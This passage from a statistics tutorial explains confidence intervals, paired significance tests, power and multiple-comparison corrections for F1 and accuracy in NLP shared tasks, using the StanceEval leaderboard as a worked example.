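If the F1 scores for Favor and Against are both near 0.90, each has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of their average, the official F_avg2, is then between 1.3 points, if the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and 1.8 points, if they always move together. On that assumption JLShen's winning score of 0.8994 has a margin of at least 2.5 points either way, about seven times the team's lead over ZHR. (Testing the lead itself takes a different calculation, because both systems labelled the same tweets.)

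In the next table, only the size of the test set changes. The F1 stays at 0.90, and the share of Favor tweets is the same as in Track 1.

| Test tweets | v | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 3.32 | ±6.5 |
| 352 | 174 | 1.77 | ±3.5 |
| 1,000 | 494 | 1.05 | ±2.1 |
| 10,000 | 4,938 | 0.33 | ±0.7 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tweets, so organisers need a hundred times as many tweets to make it ten times smaller. In a test set of the same size, a rarer class has a smaller v and a larger error.

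### The bootstrap

The formula covers one class at a time. The bootstrap is a more general method that works for almost any metric. It uses the test set as a stand-in for the population, draws new test sets from it, and measures how much the score varies between them. Nobody has to run the system again, because each item keeps its gold label and its prediction. For a test set of n items, the steps are:

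1. Draw n items at random, returning each one before drawing the next. Some items will come up several times, and about 37% will not come up at all.
2. Add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over the drawn items, and compute F1 from the totals.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the resulting scores and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The lowest and highest of the remaining scores are the ends of the 95% interval.

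This version is called the percentile bootstrap. *RDMA* (2025), a paper on finding rare diseases in health records, describes the same steps for micro-F1, with 1,000 resamples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, mostly used 9,999, the default in a common Python library. With an odd number like this, the usual percentiles fall on actual resamples rather than halfway between two. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which covers a contest on errors by image-reading language models, gives an interval beside each score, based on 25,000 resamples.

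For macro-F1, the analyst has to build a new confusion matrix from each resample, compute every class's F1 from it, and average them. The standard errors of the per-class F1 scores can't be combined as if the scores were independent, because a Favor tweet that the system labels Against lowers the F1 of both classes. A resample with many such tweets will have a low F1 for both.

For the invented system from the first section, which labelled 100 tweets, applying the delta method to the full matrix gives a standard error of 3.7 points for F_avg2, while the shortcut gives 3.0. For macro-F1 over all three labels, the standard errors are 6.1 and 5.5 points, respectively. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) derives delta-method intervals for both kinds of average. The Python library confidenceinterval implements this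 method, and *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* used it for its F1 scores.

A bootstrap resample can miss a rare class entirely. If a class has three gold items in a test set of 352, about 5% of resamples will contain none of them. When such a resample also has no predictions of that class, the class's F1 is 0/0, and the interval depends on how the scorer handles that case. *RDMA* sets such values to 0. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) instead leaves out resamples without a positive case when testing the ordinary bootstrap for proportions such as recall. Neither rule adds information about the class, and the analyst should report which one the program used.

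The interval can become uninformative even when the class is present. The invented system labelled only three None tweets correctly, and about 5% of resamples would leave out all three. F1 for None is 0 in those resamples, and because they make up more than 2.5% of the total, the 95% interval for None starts at 0.

### Which unit to resample

Both the formula and the basic bootstrap assume that items are independent, but words in the same news article are not. If a system mistakes a company's name for a person's, it will probably repeat the mistake wherever the name comes up. Counting each word or sentence in an article as separate evidence therefore makes the interval too narrow. *RDMA* avoids this problem by resampling whole documents, with all their correct and incorrect answers. If a few hospitals supplied many documents each, and the system is meant for new hospitals, resampling hospitals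 would be better.

Anglin uses a quantity from survey statistics, the design effect, to show how much this matters. For clusters of B items each, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results are within a cluster. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The interval has to be wider by the square root of the design effect. With ρ = 0.1 and three texts per author, that is about 10% wider. With 30 texts per author it is almost twice as wide, although the correlation is the same.

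Duplicates are the extreme case. If the organisers had included every Track 1 tweet twice, ρ would be 1 and the design effect 2. Because the formula counts each copy as an independent tweet, it would give a standard error for Favor of 1.3 points instead of 1.8, even though the copies add no new evidence.

There are two common ways to resample clusters. The cluster bootstrap draws authors at random and keeps all their texts, while the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts of each author it draws. Anglin simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average but did better on some authors' texts than on others'. With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time with the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical one. With about three texts per author, the cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95%, and the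 hierarchical bootstrap's intervals were somewhat too wide. Both sets of results include a small-sample correction.

StanceEval's test set may well contain several tweets by the same person. The released data include each tweet's identifier but not its author, so resampling by author would require looking the tweets up on X. The organisers removed duplicates, but a simple check can miss copies with small spelling changes. Alamr and colleagues compared their outside examples with the Track 1 tweets, both exactly and after standardising the Arabic spelling, and found no overlap. The same comparison within the test set would catch near-copies.

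The right unit to resample also depends on the claim. Track 2, the test of unfamiliar targets, has 644 tweets but only two targets, electric cars and the Trimester System. Resampling the tweets gives an interval for the score on those two targets. For unfamiliar targets in general, the sample size is two, and Thakaa's scores on them differ by 6.5 points. A bootstrap can't make up for this, because drawing two targets with replacement can produce only three different combinations. Resampling targets becomes practical when there are more of them. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) resampled whole targets to get intervals for differences in macro-F1.

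The same question comes up when a benchmark averages over datasets. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, resamples items within each dataset and then averages across datasets. The paper also calls this a hierarchical bootstrap, but unlike Anglin's version it never resamples the clusters, which here are the datasets. Its median interval for summarisation is only 0.015 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, but that reflects uncertainty about scores on the four datasets used. A fifth dataset could give a quite different result.

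When test sets are related, the way scores are averaged can even change which system comes out ahead. *A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks* (Anastasopoulos, 2019) compares two grammar-parsing systems, UDify and UDPipe, on eight collections of sentences (five Czech, two Polish and one North Sami). UDify leads 88.4 to 87.6 when scores are averaged over collections, but UDPipe leads 85.1 to 83.4 when they are averaged over languages. The example is deliberately lopsided, and one of its scores is an estimate, but real contests have similar imbalances. For example, a 2019 contest on word forms used 107 collections in 66 languages. Anyone drawing conclusions about languages should both average and resample by language.

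### How well the intervals work on small test sets

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repeated samples in which its intervals contain the true score. Researchers measure it by simulation, where they know the true score. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). By this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, which is where the 1.96 comes from.

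For their main experiment, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all, and they repeated the procedure five times. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time, rather than the expected 5%.

They recommend replacing the normal interval for accuracy with either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed one unsurprising, and it calculates the variance from each possible true accuracy instead of the observed one. It stays between 0 and 1 and does not shrink to a point when a system gets everything right. For JLShen's 302 correct labels out of 352, the normal interval is 0.821 to 0.894 and the Wilson interval is 0.818 to 0.891.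 A Bayesian credible interval starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the data.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated F1, treating every mix of true and false positives and negatives as equally likely. Percentile bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples contained the true F1 too rarely, while Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage. The Bayesian method adds 1 to each of the four counts, draws a few thousand plausible sets of underlying proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with the new counts as its parameters, and computes F1 for each set. The interval is the middle 95% of these scores.

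This comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulation drew its true values from the same distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees good average coverage. However, when the team repeated the experiments with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still covered at least as well as the normal ones. The 92.5% figure also needs some care because it is for accuracy and averages over true values near 0 and 1, where the normal approximation is worst.

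Anglin found the same weakness in the bootstrap with a different simulation, in which 10% of items were in the class of interest. With 30 to 100 items, nominal 95% intervals for F1 rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 items coverage was often still below 95%. Adding one invented item of each kind (a true positive, a false positive, a false negative and a true negative) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost every case. The extra items pull F1 towards 0.5, which mostly lowers the bottom of the interval for a good system. Their effect shrinks as the class grows, from large with ten real items to almost none with a thousand.

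André and colleagues based their simulations on the outputs of 19 real models on 12 medical image classification tasks. Macro-averaged scores needed more cases than micro-averaged ones to give reliable intervals. This is expected, since a few items in a small class can move the whole macro average. They found that the "basic" bootstrap, which flips the percentile interval around the observed score, was usually the worst of the three versions they tried. Some software offers it under that name, and it is easy to choose by mistake.

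Lam and colleagues compared four formulas for a confidence interval around the F1 of a single class. The simple Wald interval is F1 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Clopper-Pearson method finds an interval for F* from exact binomial probabilities and converts its ends to F1. The Wilson indirect method does the same with a Wilson interval, while the Wilson direct method applies Wilson's approach to F1 itself, which requires solving a fourth-degree equation. Lam and colleagues generated a million samples for each of 18 conditions. The table shows percent coverage, with average width in points in brackets, for a system with an F1 of 0.80 on a class that makes up half the test set.

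| Test items | Wald | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson direct | Wilson indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.5 (34.3) | 97.6 (38.2) | 94.9 (36.8) | 95.2 (32.8) |
| 100 | 94.1 (17.2) | 96.3 (18.3) | 94.9 (17.6) | 94.9 (17.0) |
| 1,000 | 94.9 (5.4) | 95.5 (5.5) | 95.0 (5.4) | 95.0 (5.4) |

With 25 items, the Wald interval also extended past 1 or below 0 in 23% of samples. The Wilson indirect method has the right coverage at every size here and the narrowest intervals at the smallest, although the direct method gave narrower ones for a system with a low F1. It is also easy to compute. With k = 1.96²/v, the ends of the interval for F* are

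[F* + k/2 ± √(kF*(1 − F*) + k²/4)] / (1 + k)

and the formula F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*) converts each end to F1.

Lam and colleagues also tried the four methods on a real system that looked for suggestions in 833 forum posts. It had 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.740. The Wald interval was 0.674 to 0.807 and the Wilson indirect interval was 0.669 to 0.801. The choice of method changed the endpoints by about half a point, but every interval was more than 13 points wide. Although the test set had 833 posts, only 131 of them counted towards v.

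The simple formula is good enough for a single class if the items are independent and v is in the hundreds and includes at least a few dozen errors. In simulations by Lam and colleagues, the formula's coverage was at least 94.8% in every condition with 500 or more test items, but they tried only F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.32, and the approximation gets worse close to 1. For the Track 1 example, with v = 174 and 32 errors, the simple formula gives an interval of 0.864 to 0.934, and the Wilson indirect method gives 0.858 to 0.929. The simple formula is close enough for reading a table or planning the size of a test set. Organisers who publish intervals may as well use the Wilson version for single classes, since it needs the same two numbers. For macro-F1 or related items, they need the individual predictions and a bootstrap that resamples the right unit. None of these intervals accounts for variation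 between training runs of the same method.

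## Testing whether a gap between two systems is real

JLShen's accuracy in StanceEval's Track 1 has a 95% interval of 0.818 to 0.891. The same calculation for NAMAA, in third place, gives 0.771 to 0.852. The intervals overlap, but the gap between the two systems may still be statistically significant because both labelled the same 352 tweets. A paired test compares their labels tweet by tweet.

### Why the test has to be paired

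If a test set happens to contain many easy tweets, both systems score higher than usual, and if it contains many hard ones, both score lower. The gap between them therefore varies less from one test set to another than it would if the scores were unrelated. If the two scores have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of r, the standard error of the gap is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

An unpaired test assumes that r is 0. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured r for programs that find grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects. In ten comparisons of recall between two different methods trained on the same data, the median r was 0.38. In 40 comparisons between variants of a single method, r was always positive, and it was at least 0.50 in 37 of them.

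The next table applies this to two systems whose scores each have a standard error of 1.5 points, roughly the value for the leaders of Track 1.

| Criterion | Smallest gap that passes (points) |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals do not overlap | 5.9 |
| Unpaired test at the 5% level | 4.2 |
| Paired test, r = 0.38 | 3.3 |
| Paired test, r = 0.50 | 2.9 |
| Paired test, r = 0.80 | 1.9 |

Non-overlapping intervals are good evidence of a difference, because the standard error of a gap is never larger than the sum of the two systems' standard errors, s₁ + s₂. Overlapping intervals don't show whether the systems differ, since a gap of anywhere from 1.9 to 5.9 points could be significant.

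In one of Yeh's comparisons, two methods had precision of 49% and 64%. An unpaired chi-squared test gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, so a researcher using it would have dismissed the difference. A test that allowed for the correlation between the two methods' results gave a p-value below 0.04.

### The exact McNemar test for accuracy

For accuracy, all the evidence about which system is better comes from the discordant items, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong. The exact McNemar test takes three steps:

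1. Count the items that only system A gets right (b) and the items that only system B gets right (c).
2. Set aside the items that both get right or both get wrong.
3. Calculate the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c, in either direction. This is the p-value.

The null hypothesis is that the two systems have the same true accuracy, which means that when exactly one of them is right, it is equally likely to be either. In Python, SciPy's `binomtest(b, b + c, 0.5)` runs the test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used it to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1.

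JLShen labelled 302 tweets correctly and NAMAA 287. If only one of the two systems was right on 25 tweets, JLShen must have been right on 20 of them and NAMAA on 5, and p is 0.004. If there were 65 such tweets, the split was 40 to 25, and p is about 0.08. The accuracies in the results table are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the table alone whether the gap is significant.

### What the StanceEval accuracies can settle

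Sometimes the published accuracies are enough to test a gap. In Track 1, JLShen was right on 302 tweets and ZHR on 301. JLShen must therefore have exactly one more of the discordant tweets, those that only one system got right. The split could be 1 to 0 or 10 to 9, for example, but p is exactly 1 however the errors overlap.

In Track 2, ZHR was right on 594 of the 644 tweets and JLShen on 588. Several different splits of the tweets that only one system got right would produce this difference of six.

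| Only ZHR right | Only JLShen right | Exact McNemar p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.263 |

Only the 6 to 0 split is significant at the 5% level, and it would require JLShen to be wrong on all 50 items that ZHR got wrong. This is unlikely because the systems were built differently. Albalawi and colleagues describe ZHR's system as a blend of three language models, one shown labelled examples and two fine-tuned, while JLShen's Track 2 system used one model without examples.

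The table also implies that a lead of fewer than six correct answers cannot be significant on this test at the 5% level. A lead of six tweets equals 1.7 accuracy points in Track 1 and 0.9 in Track 2.

A large enough lead is significant no matter how many errors the two systems share. The evidence for a given lead is weakest when they share no errors, since this makes the number of discordant tweets as large as possible. JLShen made 50 errors in Track 1, and even in this worst case a lead of 23 tweets gives a p-value just below 0.05. The teams from eighth place down are all at least 24 tweets behind, so JLShen was significantly more accurate than each of them, before any correction for testing many pairs. For the teams in third to seventh place, whether JLShen's lead is significant depends on how many errors they share with it. In Track 2, ZHR's lead over every team from fifth place down is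 significant even in the worst case.

These tests compare accuracy, but StanceEval ranks teams by F_avg2, which can give a different result. If the gold label is None and one system predicts Favor and the other Against, both are wrong, so the McNemar test leaves the tweet out. F_avg2 counts it as a false positive for Favor in one system and for Against in the other. Testing the F1 gap therefore requires both systems' predictions for each tweet. Albalawi and colleagues report that the JLShen team worked out confusion matrices from leaderboard scores, but even a complete matrix for each system would not show which tweets the systems labelled differently.

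In Track 1, JLShen leads ZHR by 0.34 points in F_avg2, but JLShen's score has a standard error of at least 1.3 points. Assuming ZHR's score has the same standard error, a rough calculation suggests that a test on the two systems' predictions could show a significant lead only if the scores had a correlation above 0.99.

### Approximate randomisation for F1

If two systems are equally good and make similar kinds of errors, swapping their answers on some tweets should make little difference to the gap. Approximate randomisation measures how often random swaps produce a gap as large as the observed one. It works for F1 because the analyst recomputes the whole score after each round of swaps.

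1. Compute both systems' F1 on the full test set and record the gap.
2. For each item, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two systems' predictions for that item.
3. Recompute both F1 scores from the swapped predictions and record the new gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000, and count the rounds in which the new gap is at least as large as the observed one in either direction.
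5. The p-value is (that count + 1) / (number of rounds + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the systems are interchangeable, so each pair of predictions could equally well have been swapped between them. This is slightly stronger than assuming equal true F1 scores, because a system with high precision and one with high recall can have the same F1 without being interchangeable.

Yeh used a version for tasks where systems find items in a text. It randomly reassigns only the answers that one of the two systems gave and the other did not. In the comparison mentioned above, the test set had 103 relations to find, and the methods had F1 scores of 47.5% and 35.2%. They differed on 86 answers, 34 correct and 52 wrong. Yeh ran 1,048,576 rounds, and in 14,794 of them the first method led by at least the observed 12.3 points. This gives p = 14,795 / 1,048,577 = 0.014 for a one-sided test, which counts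 only gaps in favour of the first method. When the systems differed on 20 answers or fewer, Yeh instead tried every possible reassignment, which gives an exact p-value.

Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random rounds can justify. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which compared classifiers on 900 Reddit items, ran 10,000 rounds and set the lowest possible p-value at 0.0001 for the same reason.

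### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the gap as well as a p-value. It extends the bootstrap for a single score:

1. Compute both systems' F1 on the full test set and record the gap.
2. Resample the test set as for a single score, but use the same drawn items for both systems.
3. Compute both F1 scores on the drawn items and record the gap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
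5. Take the middle 95% of the gaps as the 95% interval for the true gap.
6. For a two-sided p-value, subtract the observed gap from each resampled gap and find the share of results that are at least as far from zero as the observed gap.

The null hypothesis is that the two systems have the same F1 on the population from which the test set came. The subtraction in step 6 is needed because the resampled gaps are centred on the observed gap, while under the null hypothesis the true gap is zero. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, used a one-sided version, in which the p-value is the share of resamples where the gap is more than twice the observed gap. Other researchers use the share of resamples in which the leading system loses its lead. The two shares are about the same if the resampled gaps are spread symmetrically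 around the observed gap.

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, recommends a version of the confidence interval that corrects for bias and lopsided distributions, and provides a Python module to compute it. O'Connor's (2018) lecture slides, *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, suggest using 10,000 to 100,000 resamples. More resamples make the calculation more precise but add no evidence about the systems.

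### Choosing a test and avoiding the usual mistakes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) recommends a test built for the distribution of the gap, such as the paired t-test, if that distribution is known. Otherwise it recommends the bootstrap or randomisation, or a simpler test based on counts of wins and losses if the data are too large to resample. The t-test suits metrics that average per-item scores, which F1 does not do.

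Computing time is no obstacle for a typical shared task, so the choice of method is fairly simple. The exact McNemar test suits accuracy, a randomisation test gives a p-value for F1, and the paired bootstrap gives an interval. The bootstrap is unreliable on very small test sets, so Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues mostly limited it to samples of more than 200 in *What's in a p-value in NLP?* (2014).

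Dror and colleagues also found that only 63 of 180 experimental papers at a major conference in 2017 reported any significance test. Among those 63 papers, 21 did not name the test and 6 used an unsuitable one.

Running a t-test on bootstrap scores can make almost any gap look significant. *Identifying Reference Spans* (Moraes, Baki and colleagues, 2017) compares systems that find the passage a citation refers to. It describes drawing 10,000 bootstrap samples, computing both systems' F1 on each, and running a paired t-test on the resulting pairs. For F1 scores of 14.77% and 14.24%, it reports p = 0.0015. But a t-test treats each pair as an independent observation, when all of them come from the same test set. The test divides the spread of the gaps by the square root of the number of pairs, so drawing more resamples can make the p-value smaller. A p-value of 0.0015 from 10,000 pairs means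 that the average gap was only about 0.03 standard deviations from zero, so nearly half of the resamples would have favoured the lower-scoring system. The right approach is to read the interval or p-value directly from the resampled gaps, as in the steps above.

Related items, such as several tweets by one author, cause a similar problem, so the analyst should resample or swap them together. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), which compared ways of running coding agents, tested the differences on individual tasks, but also averaged them within each software project and tested those averages.

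Choosing the metric after seeing the results is harder for readers to notice. Søgaard and colleagues retested the top two English systems from CoNLL-2003. The p-value was about 0.15 for overall F1, but it averaged 0.02 when they could pick the most favourable of several F1 scores, including those for single entity types. They also compared two programs that label words by part of speech. The difference was significant on 3 of 10 datasets with the standard metric, and on 9 of 10 with a free choice among three metrics. Researchers can choose the sample size in a similar way. On 6 of the 10 datasets, a difference that was significant at some sample size stopped being significant when Søgaard and colleagues added more test data.

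A one-sided test can mislead if the analyst picks the direction after seeing who won, because this roughly halves the p-value. Nobody knows before a contest which team will lead, so leaderboard comparisons should be two-sided.

### The smallest gap a test set can detect

Before a contest, organisers can estimate the minimum detectable difference for their test set. This is the smallest true gap between two systems that a significance test would have a high chance, usually 80%, of detecting. That chance is called the test's power.

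For accuracy, each item contributes +1 to the gap if only system A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of discordant items and the gap is small, the variance of the average over n items is about d/n. A significant result at the 5% level needs a gap of 1.960 standard errors. For 80% of test sets to reach that, the true gap has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore gives the minimum detectable difference as

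(1.960 + 0.842) × √(d/n) ≈ 2.8√(d/n)

The next table applies this formula, with results in accuracy points.

| Test items | 2% discordant | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | – | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 352 (Track 1) | – | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 644 (Track 2) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A dash means that the formula gives a gap larger than the share of discordant items, which is impossible. The systems then disagree on too few items for the test to reach 80% power. The formula is also approximate when there are few discordant items. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 45 test scenarios, instead calculates the smallest detectable gap from the exact McNemar test. With 10 discordant scenarios this gap is 18.5 points, compared with 19.7 from the formula, and with 3 no gap is detectable.

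A gap between two systems is easier to confirm when they rarely disagree. In the long-video study, a 3.0-point gain from one kind of change was stronger evidence of a real difference than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions, because the first change affected fewer answers.

The formula also gives the number of items needed to detect a particular gap. If the StanceEval leaders disagreed on 5% of tweets and the true accuracy gap equalled the observed one, organisers would need about 49,000 tweets to detect it in Track 1 and about 4,500 in Track 2. These figures are useful for planning a new contest, but they are not grounds for discounting a result that has already been tested, because a power estimate based on the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value.

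Organisers can publish the minimum detectable difference with the leaderboard, as *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) does for a benchmark in which systems send customer messages to the right department. The test set has 322 messages in 12 languages, all written by a language model. The top five fine-tuned systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of messages, or about 12. At the 1% significance level, where the 2.8 in the formula becomes 3.42, the minimum detectable difference is 3.6 points, but the largest gap among the five systems is 2.8 points. The minimum would still be about 3.0 points at the 5% level, so the test set is too small to rank these systems reliably.

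*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) studied GLUE, then a popular set of language tests. On three of its tasks, the average improvement that papers claimed was smaller than the estimated minimum detectable difference: 1.72 points against 5.26 on WNLI (147 items), 0.63 against 1.62 on MRPC (1,725 items) and 0.57 against 1.02 on SST-2 (1,821 items). On QQP, which has 390,965 items, the average claim was 0.36 points, above the estimated minimum of 0.11. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power.

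Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose one system is truly 1 point more accurate than another, and they disagree on 5% of 352 tweets. The observed gap must be at least about 2.3 points to be significant, which would happen about 13% of the time. Every significant gap in the right direction would be at least 2.3 times the true gap.

This is why *SudoBench* flags results that are significant but smaller than the minimum detectable difference. In the example, a gap of 2.5 points would be significant although the minimum is 3.3. Such a result still counts as evidence, since the minimum is a planning figure and not a second significance threshold, but readers should doubt the size of the gap.

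There is no comparably simple formula for power with F1, but organisers can estimate it by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend. The organisers start with two systems' predictions on development data, adjusted if necessary to give the gap they want to detect. They then draw many artificial test sets of the planned size and run the randomisation test on each. The estimated power is the proportion of these sets on which the test gives a significant difference in the right direction. Development data can be a good guide to how often systems will disagree on the test set. On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the agreement rates of pairs of systems on the development and test sets.

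### When a few F1 points are meaningful

A gap of a few F1 points is good evidence of a difference when a paired interval for the gap excludes zero, and it matters in practice if it is also large enough to affect a decision. No fixed number of points guarantees that a gap meets either condition.

*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) shows how much the evidence behind similar gaps can vary. It uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 resamples to compare a text classification method with the second-best method on each dataset. The gaps are in macro-F1 points, and L1 to L3 are category levels in the same dataset.

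| Dataset | Gap | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGAR | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.016 |
| WOS L1 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.9 | < 0.001 |
| WOS L2 | 0.3 | −0.7 to 1.2 | 0.600 |
| Flipkart L1 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.194 |
| Flipkart L2 | 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.6 | 0.360 |
| Flipkart L3 | 2.7 | 1.0 to 5.5 | 0.005 |

A gap of 1.2 points is significant on two datasets but might well not be on Flipkart L1, where the interval is wide. Larger gaps can also be inconclusive. On 156 PolyRoute messages that mix languages or use Latin letters for Hindi or Arabic, one system led another by 5.1 accuracy points, but the p-value was 0.134.

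Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for a usable significance threshold in the outputs of 58 systems from a 2008 document summarisation contest. They compared every pair of systems and examined the 47 comparisons with p-values between 0.04 and 0.06. In 95% of these, the gap was below 1.10 points on ROUGE, a measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. A larger gap on the same test set is therefore probably significant. But the researchers warn against applying the figure more widely. Pairs of systems from the same research group often reached significance with smaller gaps, probably because their outputs were more alike, and a different test set would have a different threshold.

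The calculations above give a rough guide for accuracy on a few hundred items. On a test set the size of Track 1, a gap below 1.7 points cannot be significant, while one above about 6.5 points is significant for systems as accurate as the leaders, however their errors overlap. Between these limits, significance depends on how often the systems disagree. The limits do not apply to F1, where a 3-point gap in the macro average may come from a handful of items in a rare class. Without the systems' predictions, it is safest to treat a gap of a few points on such a test set as unresolved.

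The choice of significance level also matters. In experiments with grammar-parsing programs, Berg-Krikpatrick and colleagues repeatedly drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from a collection of 24,000, which they treated as the whole population. When the p-value was between 0.04 and 0.06, the system that led on the test set was truly better 92% of the time.

Søgaard and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assume one real improvement for every ten ideas that do not help, and a test that detects half of the real ones. With a 5% threshold, half of all significant results would then be false. They propose a threshold of 0.0025, which would make about 95% of significant results true. These figures depend heavily on the assumed ratio, which they base on a guess about how many failed ideas researchers would tolerate. If real improvements were as common as useless ideas, about 91% of results significant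 at the 5% level would be true under the same other assumptions. The stricter threshold therefore makes more sense for a new method found after many failed attempts than for two contest entries that differ in many ways and are unlikely to be exactly equal.

### Detectable and large enough to matter

With enough test items, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. On QQP, a gap of 0.11 accuracy points was detectable, although few users would notice one extra correct answer in 900.

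A gap can also be statistically significant and fairly large without showing much about what the systems can do. *Baszta* (2026) describes a system that detects harmful content in Polish text. On 333 test samples, it beat a rival by 2.6 points in micro-F1, 0.929 to 0.903 (95% interval 0.4 to 4.9, p = 0.011). But a classifier that labelled every text "crime" and nothing else scored 0.910, because 322 of the 333 texts carried that label. The lead over the rival is probably real, but this score is poor evidence that either system can distinguish between kinds of harm.

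Bestgen argues that researchers should report the difference between two systems and its interval instead of relying on a verdict of significant or not significant. In one of Bestgen's examples, five systems judged opinions in laptop reviews. MemNet was significantly better than TD-LSTM and ATAE-LSTM was not, but the lower ends of the intervals for these two differences were almost identical, so the different verdicts reflected a tiny difference in the evidence. In another comparison, the gap was almost 5 accuracy points, but the interval ran from 1.3 to 8. The gain could have been substantial or nearly negligible, and a verdict of "significant" would have hidden this.

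A non-significant result can be just as misleading as a significant one. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared two ways of adapting language models and found no significant difference in accuracy on one dataset (p = 0.243). The interval for the F1 gap ran from −1.0 to +5.0 points, so the methods might be equally good, or one might be 5 points better.

To show that two systems are practically equal, the analyst has to choose a margin and test whether the true gap lies inside it. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, which in practice means checking that the whole 90% interval for the gap is inside the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this to claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, using a margin of 2 accuracy points fixed in advance. If the test set was too small to support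 a claim, the paper calls the claim underpowered rather than false, since the models may well be equal. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) urges researchers comparing compressed models to state the minimum detectable difference before running the test.

StanceEval's Track 1 leaders would probably fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. If only JLShen were right on 9 tweets and only ZHR on 8, the 90% interval for the accuracy gap would run from about −1.6 to +2.2 points. We could then conclude neither that JLShen was better nor that the two systems were within 2 points of each other.

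The margin depends on what the system is for, so it cannot come from statistics alone. A newspaper that sorts 10,000 tweets a day would have 100 fewer to correct for each extra point of accuracy, and can compare this with the cost of running a larger model. Bestgen leaves the choice of margin to researchers and their communities, and suggests that when an interval includes zero, they choose between the systems on other grounds, such as cost. Organisers can help by publishing a margin with the task rules, before any results are in.

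## Turning pairwise tests into a ranking with ties

StanceEval's Track 1 has 21 ranked teams, which gives 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 pairs to compare. If all 21 systems were equally good, tests at the 5% level would find a significant difference in 10 or 11 pairs on average. The chance of at least one false positive would be about 93%, assuming roughly normal scores and the same correlation between every two systems. A ranking built from pairwise tests therefore needs a correction for the number of tests and a way to show which systems do not differ significantly.

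### Correcting for the number of pairs

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm in a whole set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 210 pairs would need a p-value below 0.00024. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences:

1. Sort the p-values of the K tests from smallest to largest.
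2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, until the largest faces 0.05 itself.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

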